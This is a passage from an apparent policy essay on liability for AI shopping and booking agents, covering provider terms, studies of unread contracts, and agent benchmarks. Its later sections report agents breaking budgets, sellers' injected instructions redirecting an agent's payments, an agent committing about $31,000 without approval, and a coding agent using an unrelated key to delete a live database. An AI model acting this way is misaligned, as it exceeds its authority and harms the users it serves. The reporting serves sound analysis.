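OpenAI now addresses delegation more directly than Anthropic does. Its consumer contract has two main parts. The *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, mostly concern text and other output. The *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, contain a section on "dots", the company's personal agents. ConductAtlas dates the new duties for people who use dots to September 30. The consumer terms expressly incorporate the service terms, which therefore bind individuals as well as businesses, although Loyal Agents had classified them as business documents.

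Under the new section, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent and are responsible for what it does on their behalf, including its transactions. They must set appropriate limits, supervise the agent in proportion to what could go wrong, monitor their accounts, and promptly report any transaction errors to the bank or payment provider. The finding that contracts treat delegation as mere use is now partly out of date, because OpenAI's terms explicitly address delegated authority, though they still assign the consequences to the user.

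The words "on your behalf" are open to dispute. The buyer could claim that a purchase above a stated limit was not made on their behalf, since they had ruled it out. OpenAI could reply that it had told the buyer, in the same section, to review what the agent did. The section doesn't address an agent that ignores a clear limit, which is the case a user would most want it to cover.

OpenAI's terms offer somewhat better remedies than Anthropic's. They exclude liability for indirect and consequential losses but not direct ones, and the price of the wrong ticket is arguably a direct loss. They cap liability at the greater of $100 and twelve months' fees for the service concerned, which comes to $240 in the example. Only businesses have to indemnify OpenAI.

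Google's US terms, which took effect on July 30, cap its liability at the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees (Google, 2026). They also require an indemnity only from businesses. Unlike the other two providers, Google expressly lifts its limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. That exception could matter if a provider knew that an update had made its agent misread fares but left it running. For ordinary mistakes, Google is liable only if it breaches its terms, and it makes few promises in them because it disclaims accuracy and reliability.

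| US consumer terms | In effect from | Most that a $20-a-month subscriber of a year's standing could recover of the $900 | Must a consumer indemnify the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 8, 2025 | $120, or nothing if the exclusion holds | Yes |
| OpenAI | January 1, 2026 | $240 | No, only businesses |
| Google | July 30, 2026 | $240 | No, only businesses |

The amounts in the table are maximums. To collect anything, the buyer must first show that the provider broke an obligation, and the disclaimers make that hard.

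Google's general terms have no section on agents, but its business terms have included one. The December 2025 version of *Gemini Enterprise* (2025), which Google has since replaced, made customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for all the actions the agents perform. OpenAI's consumer terms allocate responsibility in much the same way, though a firm with its own technical staff is better able to supervise software than someone using an agent to book a holiday.

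According to Loyal Agents, xAI caps its liability for Grok at the greater of the fees paid and $100. xAI also prohibits using Grok for "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's safety, legal rights or material interests. If such a decision turns out badly, the user has already broken the contract by delegating it to the agent.

Microsoft's terms were hard to find. The "terms" link on the Copilot site took Pandit and colleagues to a marketing page, including when they tried other devices and browsers. They eventually found a document titled "Copilot Terms of Use" through a web search. They list Microsoft among the five companies that offer their services "as is".

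How a user must pursue a claim affects what it is worth. OpenAI's US users must first try to settle informally, for up to 60 days, and then go to individual arbitration, with no class actions. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Small claims court is available either way, which is useful for a dispute over $240 because few lawyers would take it on. Google's general terms have no arbitration clause but send disputes exclusively to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. A customer in Maine would have to decide whether a $240 claim justified the trip.

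### One company, two countries

The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on the same day as the US version, so the two can be compared fairly directly. It also makes the user responsible for all actions and includes the same warning that these actions may not work as intended. Its liability cap is similar, at the greater of £100 and six months' fees.

Most of the remaining terms are milder. Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or breach of the terms, and it does not ask consumers to indemnify it. It gives 30 days' notice, where possible, before materially reducing the service, but in the US it reserves the right to change the service at any time without notice. It also confirms that nothing in the contract limits paying subscribers' legal right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and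 as described.

That last clause could decide the flight case. A UK subscriber could argue that an agent that ignores a typed price limit is not fit for booking travel, so the cap doesn't apply. The argument might fail, particularly if Anthropic never advertised Claude for that purpose, but the US contract is written to rule it out altogether.

In its US terms, Anthropic calls the limits on its liability essential and states that it would not offer the service on those terms without them. In the UK, it offers the service without the blanket exclusion or the indemnity. This suggests that Anthropic can sell the product without the harshest US clauses. It is weaker evidence about what dropping them would cost, because UK consumers may rarely claim, and a company might raise prices or withdraw features if they claimed more often.

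Google's latest revision followed the same pattern. In *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), a notice emailed to users in June, Google told people in the European Economic Area that their version now reflected its duty to provide legally required updates and included an online button for withdrawing from a contract. People elsewhere got new disclaimers, including some about AI output. Some of the US clauses may be unenforceable, but a customer who assumes they are valid may never find out.

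### Why providers write the terms this way

The providers' case is partly technical. Anthropic describes language models as frontier technology that is still improving, and OpenAI refers to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". Both are right that nobody can promise an error-free agent. But a company can pay for mistakes without promising that none will happen, as an insurer does.

A better reason is that the user controls what the agent may access. OpenAI's section on agents centers on this point. Someone who gives an agent a card with a $10,000 limit and tells it to "sort out the holiday" creates a risk that the provider can't see or price. The terms instruct users to set limits but give those who comply no more protection than those who don't.

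Providers also need a limit on their liability, since one faulty update could ruin a small firm. But fees are a poor basis for that limit, because the possible loss depends on how much the agent can spend. A cap based on the subscription price stays at $120 whether the agent is buying groceries or business-class flights. A limit tied to the spending authority the user gave the agent would fit the risk better, and the provider could control its exposure by restricting that authority.

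OpenAI's payment system suggests that terms like these don't always make providers careless, even though careful design doesn't reduce the claims they face. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet, launched in November for some US subscribers, that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), users review the items and total, choose a card, and approve the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. With these steps, the flight buyer would probably have noticed the $900, though perhaps not that the fare was non-refundable.

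So a provider may add a costly safeguard even when its contract makes the user bear the loss. It could be protecting its reputation or responding to the card networks, which built the wallet with OpenAI and have their own reasons to avoid disputed payments. The safeguard may change, however. Steele reports that the company wants agents to have more control over purchases in time. The contract already makes users responsible for transactions, and that rule would also cover purchases that nobody approved individually.

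The wallet also shows that the contracts give an incomplete picture. OpenAI advertises that it preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, so the buyer may get the money back from the card issuer while the provider owes nothing. Some US banks have begun to revise their own agreements to deal with purchases by agents. A provider might also refund a wrong booking out of goodwill. None of the three studies followed a complaint from start to finish, and Pandit and colleagues told their coders to record only what the documents stated. Anthropic may never have invoked its indemnity against a consumer, or providers may quietly refund most customers who complain. A company could have good reasons to give such refunds while keeping the strict wording as a defence against fraud or mass claims.

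If providers do refund generously, users lose less than the terms suggest. The terms would still matter to anyone who was refused a refund, and a buyer choosing between two agents can't compare refund practices that neither company has published.

### Shops and platforms with their own rules for agents

A user who complies with the provider's terms can still break another company's. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers were banning AI agents from their platforms when OpenAI launched its wallet. Amazon, which blocks outside shopping agents, sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet browser's activity on Amazon's site. The dispute is largely about whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use a store's site when the store has refused it access.

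Sellers have understandable reasons for such bans. Software that opens thousands of pages can slow a website down, and a shop that can't tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's may face more disputed payments. The AI companies also restrict automated access to their own services. Anthropic forbids consumers to access Claude through a bot or script unless they use a developer key or have its express permission. OpenAI prohibits automatically extracting data from its services, and Google bars automated access that ignores the machine-readable instructions on its pages.

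The agent reaches the shop's terms before the user does and may never show them to the user. OpenAI's service terms state that third-party terms may apply to an agent's purchases, but don't make the agent responsible for checking them. Anthropic goes further in the US, where users warrant that they have every right and permission needed for Claude to take actions, including permission to connect with other companies' services. If the agent goes to an airline that bars automated bookings, the user may already have broken that warranty, even if the agent chose the airline. The indemnity covers breaches of the terms, so the user could also be liable under it for the airline's complaint.

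Platforms that do admit agents tend to hold the owner responsible. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, makes owners answer for what their agents do there. This makes sense for the platform, which has no contract with the agent's provider and needs someone it can hold to its rules. But the owner may be no better than the platform at predicting what the agent will do, and has usually agreed not to recover any resulting losses from the provider.

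## What studies of consumers show about unread terms

Users accept providers' clauses with a click, and records of online behaviour suggest that hardly any of them look at the text first. Legal scholars call this the no-reading problem. If consumers accept terms without reading them, their acceptance is weak evidence of what they agreed to. Unread terms can still harm consumers later. In experiments, people blamed a customer for a fee hidden in a contract he hadn't read, and tenants who found a legally void clause in their lease gave up money their landlord owed them.

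### How many shoppers open the contract

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, counted how often people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. Their data came from a research company that recorded, with permission, every web page a representative panel of US households visited and how long they spent on each. The study followed 45,091 households across the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. All the companies posted their licences online and none made buyers click through them, so shoppers chose whether to open one.

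Some people visit a software company's website for a manual or a help forum and have no intention of buying. Bakos and colleagues therefore tried three definitions of a shopping visit. For the companies that charged for their software, the results were similar:

| What counted as a shopping visit | Visits | Visits in which the licence was open for at least a second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
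| At least five pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Shopper started to pay | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

The highest rate for these companies, 0.17%, came from combining each person's visits to a company over the month and counting only those who started to pay. Even these figures overstate how much people read, because the median visitor to a licence page left after 29 seconds, long enough to read about 130 words of a document that averaged nearly 2,300. In 148,552 visits to paid and free software companies, the researchers found only three shoppers who had looked up licence terms on any of 25 popular review and technology sites. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) later published the study with a larger sample of 90 companies, and again only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

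The scarcity of readers is a serious problem for the theory that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. Bakos and colleagues estimated how many readers that would take, using technical support as an example of a term buyers value. Sellers' prices for support suggested that including it would cost roughly 20% of the price of the software. Suppose every reader refuses to buy without support, and nobody else notices whether it is included. A seller that leaves it out saves 20% of its revenue and loses only the readers, so it will include support only if readers make up at least 20% of its customers, about 200 times the share the study found.

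An AI provider could likewise lose less money by keeping a clause that denies refunds for wrong bookings than by dropping it. Suppose 0.2% of its $20-a-month subscribers read the terms and would all leave over the clause. Keeping it would cost the provider 4 cents a month per subscriber. Dropping it would cost 15 cents a month even for a subscriber who booked only one flight a year, because refunds in the earlier example still came to $1.80 a booking after the software fix.

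The study doesn't prove that the licences were unfair. A seller might offer decent terms to protect its reputation even if nobody reads them, and Bakos and colleagues had no way to test for that. The data are also almost twenty years old. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, perhaps because they trusted those sellers less. This may matter for agents because the best-known ones come from large companies, whose terms people may feel least need to check.

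### A first-born child as payment

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people would notice an outrageous clause if the terms were put in front of them, which browsing records can't show. The participants were 543 undergraduates who thought they were signing up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and allowed the company to share their data with the US National Security Agency and with employers.

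The students could accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Everyone had to go through the terms of service page, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on it, and 93% agreed to the terms. According to the researchers, 98% missed the planted clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, this time with terms that required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". The older participants were somewhat more careful. They spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms, and 83.4% accepted them. More than three-quarters again skipped the privacy policy. In a survey the paper cites, 65% of people over 50 said they read such policies, so self-reports of reading are evidently unreliable.

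The acceptance rates are weaker evidence than the reading times. Someone who noticed the kidney clause might have agreed anyway, knowing that no court would enforce it, and the participants thought they were only evaluating a website. But nobody can understand a 16-minute document in 51 seconds. Students who rejected the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading may have changed a few minds, or suspicious people may have read more.

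Length was only one of the things that put people off reading policies. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner under the same title as the first study, Obar (2016) quotes a participant who disliked having to get through "boring pages about privacy and security" to reach something more interesting. Obar compares reading policies to homework and concludes that making them shorter, simpler or easier to find won't help much unless people also see a reason to read them. People who use an agent to book a flight probably feel the same way about its terms.

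### Making the terms easier to find

In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers that drafts model rules, recommended that online software sellers display the full licence beside an "I agree" button instead of behind a link at the bottom of the page, so that more people would read it. Marotta-Wurgler (2011), in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, compared the two designs using the browsing records of 47,399 households on the websites of 81 software sellers. The button raised the share of shoppers who viewed the licence by about 0.36 percentage points, from 1% or less. She estimates that readership would have to rise ten- to a hundredfold before readers could plausibly influence sellers.

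Even people who read the licence didn't seem to act on it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012) found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that they were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. They may not have understood what they read, may have expected rival products to have similar terms, or may have cared much more about the software. In any of these cases, a seller that improved its terms would have gained few customers.

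Prominent terms can even make consumers worse off. Marotta-Wurgler warns that a court might see that the terms were prominent, assume that competition had shaped them, and become more willing to enforce harsh clauses. Buyers would then have less protection without being any better informed.

### Who gets the blame after a loss

People do think about unread terms when a clause costs somebody money. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, ran a series of experiments on how they judge the person who lost out. In one, 100 adults recruited online read about Kevin, who activates a new credit card without reading the contract. A month later he discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Half the participants first read a version with a two-page contract, and the other half one with a 15-page contract. These shares agreed with each statement:

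| Statement | 2-page contract | 15-page contract |
|---|---|---|
| It is reasonable to expect Kevin to read the contract | 76% | 34% |
| Kevin consented to the fee | 86% | 82% |
| Companies should explain fees in some other way | 92% | 96% |
| Hidden fees like this should be banned | 82% | 88% |

Most people thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to read 15 pages, yet they were about as likely to say that Kevin had consented to the long contract as to the short one. They also blamed him about as much, with average scores of 5.48 for the short contract and 5.28 for the long one on a seven-point scale. Only the difference in how reasonable they thought it was to expect him to read was statistically significant. When participants saw both versions, they blamed him a little less for the long contract, but this drop was about a third as large as the drop in perceived reasonableness.

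In her next experiment, Wilkinson-Ryan asked 149 people whether a car buyer had consented to a warranty clause that excluded vandalism, which the buyer hadn't read. Half of them also learned that someone had since scratched the car. Average agreement that the buyer had consented was 5.55 out of seven in that half and 4.66 in the other, although she had done the same thing in both versions. In a similar story about home insurance, agreement rose from 4.80 to 5.20, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People might have given the earlier answers because they believe that anyone who signs a contract takes a chance on what is in it, whatever its length, but that belief doesn't easily explain why later damage would change their judgment of consent.

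Wilkinson-Ryan attributes this to a wish to see the marketplace as fair, which is easier if people who lose money are to blame for it. The samples were small and the stories were invented, so the size of the effect in real disputes is uncertain. But its direction matters for disclosure policy. She argues that a disclosure nobody reads can do harm, contrary to what lawmakers often assume, because it gives everyone a reason to blame the customer afterwards.

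*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of consumers who signed contracts because of a deception. Clauses they had ignored when they signed still had a significant effect on them after they discovered that the company had deceived them.

### Void clauses that still work

An experiment with tenants in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) suggests that banning a harsh clause may do little if the clause stays in the contract, even when a customer has lost money and wants it back, which is when the ban should help most.

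Furth-Matzkin asked 397 Massachusetts residents to imagine renting a flat in Boston and to read and sign one of three leases, assigned at random, that differed in a single clause. In one, the landlord accepted liability for damage caused by the landlord's negligence. In another, the landlord disclaimed all such liability, which Massachusetts law doesn't allow. The third didn't mention liability for negligence. Participants then learned that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about it, and that the water had ruined their television. A repair would cost $200 and a new set $400. The law supported their claim, as the state's highest court had held a landlord liable in a 2011 dispute over a leaking roof, despite a similar disclaimer.

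Participants described in their own words what they would do. Two coders who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the answers, counting people as giving up if they said they would pay and mentioned no other step, such as calling the landlord. Tenants with the void disclaimer were about eight times as likely to bear the cost as tenants whose lease acknowledged the landlord's liability. They also did worse than tenants whose lease didn't mention liability, so the clause itself discouraged people from taking other steps.

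A second experiment tested whether tenants would correct the mistake by searching online. Tenants whose lease contained the void clause were less likely to search for their rights, and those who did search were still influenced by the clause. In a third experiment, Furth-Matzkin gave tenants accurate information about the law, which significantly reduced the harm. She cautions that people may find legal information harder to absorb in real life than in a study.

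The tenants in these experiments had nothing at stake, and someone with a real broken television might at least phone the landlord. On the other hand, the participants all had to read the lease, while in practice a clause can deter only people who look at it. Many do look once they have a problem. In a survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had had a rental problem said they had checked their lease because of it. Public Citizen's *Paper on the Use of Unenforceable Terms in Consumer Contracts* puts the survey's size at 279 tenants.

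Void clauses are common, at least in leases. Furth-Matzkin found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of 70 Massachusetts leases, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) reports on a later study of 170,000 Philadelphia leases from 2005 to 2019. Two professors found that these were also likely to contain unenforceable terms and had tilted sharply towards landlords over time. A major reason was that more landlords used shared forms, which landlord associations had written and anyone could buy online for a small fee. A landlord who downloads such a form may not know that parts of it are void.

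AI companies have lawyers and are less likely to make that mistake. But several exclude liability only "as far as the law allows", or in similar words. That phrase lets a company use one clause for customers in many places, including those where a court would strike it down. A lawyer reads it as a warning that the clause may not apply, but the buyer of the $900 ticket probably sees only that the company owes nothing.

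If the clause discourages enough claims, it also weakens the provider's reason to improve its agent. When a provider must refund wrong bookings and every affected user claims, the $2 software fix from the earlier example saves $7.20 in refunds, so the provider will install it. If only a quarter of them claim, the fix saves $1.80, which is less than it costs. The provider breaks even when about 28% claim. A law that voids the clause but leaves it in the contract might therefore fail to change how the agent works, even if courts applied the law perfectly in every case that reached them.

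So a ban would have to cover the wording itself and penalize providers that leave a void clause in the contract. Regulators would have to enforce it, because the customers misled by the clause are the least likely to complain. Furth-Matzkin's third experiment also suggests that telling people their rights when they suffer a loss would help. Providers could, for instance, be required to display the refund rule on the page where users report a wrong booking.

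### Shorter terms and targeted warnings

Most attempts to fix the problem of unread terms have tried to get people to read them. Lawmakers could change where sellers put the terms, make them shorter and plainer, or have someone rate them. Some evidence suggests that brevity helps. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which nearly 80% of participants who got only a link to a privacy statement agreed without opening it. Those who were shown the 451-word statement looked at it for close to a minute, roughly half the time it would take to read.

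The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object that consumers face far too many disclosures, however well each one is written. Wilkinson-Ryan retells their story of Chris Consumer, who in a single day encounters detailed terms for many things, including vitamins, a toaster, a car mechanic, a web browser, a flu shot and a football broadcast. According to a 2008 estimate, reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take about 40 minutes a day. Even if every company cut its policy to a quarter of its length, reading privacy policies alone would still take ten minutes a day, and few people would do it.

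Pandit and colleagues found that all six AI services they studied could revise their terms at any time, giving customers 30 days to accept the new version or leave. Someone who read the terms when opening an account would have to read them again after each revision to know who pays for a wrong booking.

Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, accept that people won't read whole contracts and try to make better use of the little attention they have. Schwartz had earlier argued, with Wilde as his coauthor, that comparison shoppers could discipline sellers. Under the 2014 proposal, a company would find out what its typical customer expects in the contract. It could enforce a term that was worse than expected only if it disclosed the term in a warning box with a standard border designed by the government. The box would list the most important surprises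 first, and it would exclude terms that met or exceeded expectations so that companies couldn't bury the bad ones. Ayres and Schwartz tried out the first step, finding out what customers expect, on Facebook's terms.

For an AI travel agent, the warning box might contain one sentence: "If the agent ignores your price limit, you pay." More people would read that than read the terms now, and some might decide to book their own flights. But the approach requires warnings only for terms that customers don't expect, and expectations change. If every provider refuses refunds for a few years and the press reports it, customers will come to expect it, and the clause will no longer need a warning. A warning also can't help people choose a better contract if all the major providers have the same clause.

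Wilkinson-Ryan's findings suggest another drawback of prominent warnings. If people already blame a customer who missed a clause on page 12, they would probably blame one who missed a warning in a box even more. That seems fair if the warning let the user avoid the loss, as a confirmation screen for a particular ticket does. It is less fair if the user read a general warning six months earlier and could act on it only by giving up the service.

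### Software that reads the contract

People could also have AI read the terms for them. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, think many will, because most people don't want to deal with even a few paragraphs of legal text. They imagine software that briefly interviews users about what they will accept, then rejects any terms outside those limits. The software wouldn't need to negotiate, which matters because large platforms almost never do.

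Pasquale and Carter doubt that the market will supply such tools honestly. A consumer group could offer one, but the companies whose contracts it criticized could jointly promote a more lenient rival. Those companies may also run the app stores where people would look for the group's tool. The precedent is search engines, which once separated advertisements clearly from other results but now do so less clearly. Pasquale and Carter also worry that even well-informed users might let a bank's app track them in return for a small discount, giving the bank data worth far more than the discount.

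The tools will sometimes be wrong. US law on electronic transactions allows software to form a contract even if no human has reviewed it, so a user could be bound by terms the tool accepted by mistake. Pasquale and Carter suggest that the user might then seek compensation from the tool's developer, though the law on such claims is still developing. If the developer's terms resemble those of the large AI companies, they will also include a disclaimer and a liability cap.

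It is hard to say how often a tool would go wrong. Pasquale and Carter cite CLAUDETTE, a research project that trained software on 50 consumer contracts and reported in 2019 that the software detected 80% of potentially unfair clauses. Language models have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to current tools. Finding a suspicious clause is also easier than working out whether it is valid. The tenant with the broken television needed to know that the clause was void in Massachusetts, which depends on a statute and not on anything in the lease.

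Reading tools might therefore help more after a loss than before a purchase. Before signing up, even a perfectly accurate tool would find warranty disclaimers in every large provider's terms, and the user would have to accept them or go without. After a wrong booking, the same tool could tell the user that a clause doesn't apply and draft the complaint. The tenants Furth-Matzkin studied did better when they had accurate information, and an AI tool could supply it at the right time. It might not do so reliably, though, if it was built by the provider the user is complaining about.

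### From leases and licences to agents

Researchers have hardly begun to repeat these studies with people who use AI agents. The finding most likely to apply to them is that people don't read terms, because it has held for students and older adults, for free and paid services, and for different ways of presenting the text. People might read more when more is at stake, and an agent can lose its user $900, far more than the $64 price of the typical program in the study by Bakos and colleagues. But the sign-up page shows only the price of $20 a month, not how much the user could lose.

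These studies don't show that users would ignore a confirmation screen. They measured attention to long legal documents that had little to do with what people were trying to do. Text such as "$900, non-refundable" concerns what the user asked for and takes two seconds to read. People looked at the 451-word statement for a minute, so short text in plain view does get some attention. But they saw it only once, and a regular user of an agent might see a confirmation screen every day.

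Blame is harder to predict. In Wilkinson-Ryan's stories, only the customer and the company could be at fault, and the customer had overlooked something. The flight buyer typed "refundable, under $500", and the software did the opposite, so observers might well blame the software or its provider. Yet OpenAI's terms now require users to supervise their agents, and someone who learns of that duty after the loss could decide that the buyer should have been watching. An experiment could test this by telling people the same story with and without the supervision clause.

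The effect of void clauses seems more likely to carry over to users of AI agents. Like tenants, they turn to the contract after a loss, don't know the law and find a clause that assigns the loss to them. They may be even less sure that they have a claim, because they can't see why the agent bought the wrong ticket, whereas a tenant can see a hole in the roof.

Agents also accept sellers' contracts, such as an airline's fare conditions, and unlike their users they can read every word in seconds. If agents routinely compared terms as well as prices, and enough people shopped through them, the share of informed buyers could pass the 20% threshold that Bakos and colleagues calculated, and sellers would then have a reason to improve their terms. This would work only if agents compared the terms that matter to their users. Sellers that could recognize agents might also offer them better terms and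 keep the worse ones for humans.

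## How agents go wrong and what the user can see

OpenAI's terms require users to supervise their agents, and under Anthropic's US terms users should not rely on an agent's actions without independent confirmation. Both requirements depend on an attentive user being able to catch a mistake in time. In the largest experiment on the question, people approved most of the clearly dangerous actions they were shown. Even a user who spots a wrong purchase often can't tell what caused it, and so can't tell who could have prevented it.

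### Five causes of the same wrong ticket

At least five kinds of failure could leave a user with a $900 non-refundable ticket.

| Cause | How it could happen | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | The user asks for "a flight to Chicago" and mentions neither price nor refunds | The user, or the provider if the agent could have asked |
| Misread instruction | The agent loses the word "refundable" while breaking the task into steps | The provider |
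| Out-of-scope action | The agent finds nothing under $500 and buys the $900 ticket anyway | The provider |
| Manipulation | A seller's page steers the agent toward the expensive ticket | The seller, or the provider by making the agent harder to mislead |
| Fault in another company's system | The airline's page leaves out a fee or a fare condition | The airline |

Gabison and Xian point out that anticipating every situation a task might involve is impractical, so every request leaves something out. A human travel agent fills the gaps by asking questions. If an AI agent buys without asking, a gap in the request can lead to a loss, and it isn't obvious that the user should bear all of it.

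The limits of a task can be just as unclear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 actions by an AI assistant and classes seven of them as overreach. One of the seven is calling the airport to confirm the user's flight, which some travellers would welcome. If the user has typed in a price limit, there is much less room to argue about whether the agent exceeded it.

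### Agents that bargain and shop

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested whether agents keep to such a limit. They had one AI agent haggle with another over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer's agent was told to reject any deal above the user's budget. Each of the nine models played both buyer and seller, with budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the estimated wholesale price.

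Agents broke the budget at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o mini to 11.76% for a small Qwen model. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, had a rate of 2.73%, so bargaining skill didn't guarantee that an agent would stay within budget. Every violation came when the budget was below the retail price, where the right choice was often to walk away. By analogy, an agent would be most likely to break a $500 limit when no refundable ticket costs less than $500, which is also when the user most needs the limit.

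Agents also lost users money without breaking any instructions. When given generous budgets, some of the weaker agents revealed how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. Against the same strong seller, weaker buying agents paid 1% to 2% more than a strong one did. That comparison mostly reflects real estate, since the average purchase was $1.4 million. A user who checked such a purchase against the original request would find nothing wrong.

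Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found a similar hidden loss in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest restaurant or contractor with the items and features the customer wanted, such as outdoor seating. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The commercial models did better than a simple rule of picking the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring the other features. But every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time.

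Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but the agent usually stopped before checking. When the researchers gave agents a hundred search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The customer would see a dinner that fit the request but would not learn about a cheaper one without repeating the search by hand.

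Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *EComAgentBench* (2026), published in June, tested newer models on 662 shopping tasks in which the request stated only some of what the customer wanted. The agent had to find the rest in the customer's profile or ask for it.

| Model | Tasks finished | Acceptable product chosen | Requirements met: in the request | Requirements met: in the profile | Requirements met: learned by asking |
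|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.6% | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |

Both models met stated requirements more often than unstated ones, which supports asking users to be specific, but they still missed between 12% and 19% of the stated requirements. GPT-5.4 finished almost every task, but about half its tasks ended with the wrong product. Opus 4.6 gave up more often and ended with the wrong product in about 27% of tasks. Ranking the models by tasks completed would hide this difference, which matters because an agent that gives up wastes the user's time, while one that finishes with the wrong product may also spend the user's money.

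Agents make some wrong choices because they don't check their assumptions. *Shopping Companion* (2026) classified 69 failed GPT-5 shopping runs using another language model. In 39%, the agent had asserted a product feature, such as "pet-safe", without confirming it on the product's page, usually because the product's title suggested it. In another 10%, the agent had made up a preference for the customer. A booking agent could similarly buy a non-refundable fare because the name "Flex" suggested it was refundable. The provider could prevent much of this by having the software confirm each required feature before it pays.

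*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight smaller models that anyone can download and run, giving each 100 shopping trials. One tended to buy items nobody had asked for, while another did too little and ran out of turns in 63% of its trials. On orders for several items, success rates ranged from 30% to 67%. Someone who buys a cheap agent built on such a model may get a very different error rate from someone using a leading one, even though the disclaimers are much the same.

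### Sellers, web pages and missing information

An agent reads text written by people who want its user's money, and some of them may try to mislead it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses put false claims or instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but some of the attacks redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. The customers had made the same requests in both cases. The difference was the model, which the provider chooses.

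Newer results also suggest that the provider controls most of this risk. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported on 72 attack scenarios that an outside firm had run ten times against each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen data. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded when Anthropic's automatic checks protected them. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer before the results came out, so the ranking of the two companies may not last. The drop from 19% to 6% is more informative here, because a safeguard that only the provider could build cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

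Providers have less control over what honest sellers leave out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) is a benchmark that keeps the agent's task the same and varies the seller's website. It opens with an agent that has read everything a page shows about a stay and still can't tell whether it fits the budget. If the agent books and the final charge is too high, the seller's page caused much of the problem. The provider is also partly responsible, because a cautious agent would have stopped and reported that the price was incomplete.

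### Losses outside the laboratory

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the incident closest to the flight example, though the sum was much larger. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman told the organizers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

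Heyneman had authorized the agent to get him in, and a sponsorship is one way to do that, so a provider could call his instruction vague. Yao accepts that the wording of such a request can support either reading, and asks instead whether the agent ever presented the commitment to Heyneman for approval. That seems a better test for large sums, because few people would think to write "do not spend $31,000" in a request for meetings.

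Business users have had losses too. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login credentials. It found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer-facing database. Cursor could have required approval for deletions, Anthropic could have trained the model to stop, the cloud provider could have restricted what the key could do, and PocketOS could have kept the key out of reach. The question of which of them "caused" the loss has no single answer, but it may be possible to identify who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

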